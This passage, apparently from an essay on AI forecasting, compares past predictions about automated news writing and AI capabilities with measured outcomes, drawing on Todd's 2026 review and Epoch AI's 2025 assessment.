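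This would have been an excellent forecast about templates, since AP's earnings stories have remained almost unchanged, but a poor one about software writing the news. A prediction that software would write 2% or 3% of newspaper articles in the mid-2020s would have been too low by a factor of three or four, judging by the share measured in 2025, which probably leaves out template stories altogether.

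The larger mistake would have been about where the text appeared, because nobody extrapolating from match reports would have looked at opinion pages. In summer 2025, Pangram flagged 4.5% of opinion pieces in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, compared with 0.7% of other articles in the same papers. The flagged writers were mostly guest contributors, including politicians and executives, who had drafted their pieces outside any newsroom system.

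The forecaster could have taken a warning from GPT-3, an LLM that OpenAI released in 2020 and that could write passable articles from a short instruction. But a trend line for template adoption did not account for LLMs. A forecaster who noticed GPT-3 would have had to decide how far to depart from the trend, with no record of LLM adoption to use instead.

### When forecasters were too slow

Most AI forecasters have recently made the opposite mistake from Hammond's and expected too little progress. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. The general public and superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

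Todd's clearest examples are about what AI can do. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September of that year. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate of when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, which the survey had used as its example.

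Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* is a more favorable review. It compares median forecasts with results for that year and finds most of them close. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The main exception was a cybersecurity test, on which AI did 20 points better than forecast. These forecasts ran only to the end of 2025, whereas many of Todd's examples run further, giving a steady underestimate of the pace more time to build up.

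Todd's own results also suggest why Hammond's forecast could be too fast and recent forecasts too slow. AI's score on FrontierMath was almost three times Todd's forecast. Forecasts of AI use were closer. Most expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Forecasts of no large effect on economic output or employment by now were right. The more directly a forecast was about what organisations do with AI, the less it underestimated. Hammond's forecast was about what organisations do, because the share of news that computers write depends on what publishers want as well as on what software can produce.

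He was also selling the software, so Todd's finding about company leaders is relevant. Todd suggests correcting for their optimism by assuming that something they predict in six months will take six to 18. The same multiplier would put Hammond's 90% between 2027 and 2057, a range so wide that it hardly tests the forecast. It would extend his Pulitzer forecast to September 2026, and no computer program had won by then either.
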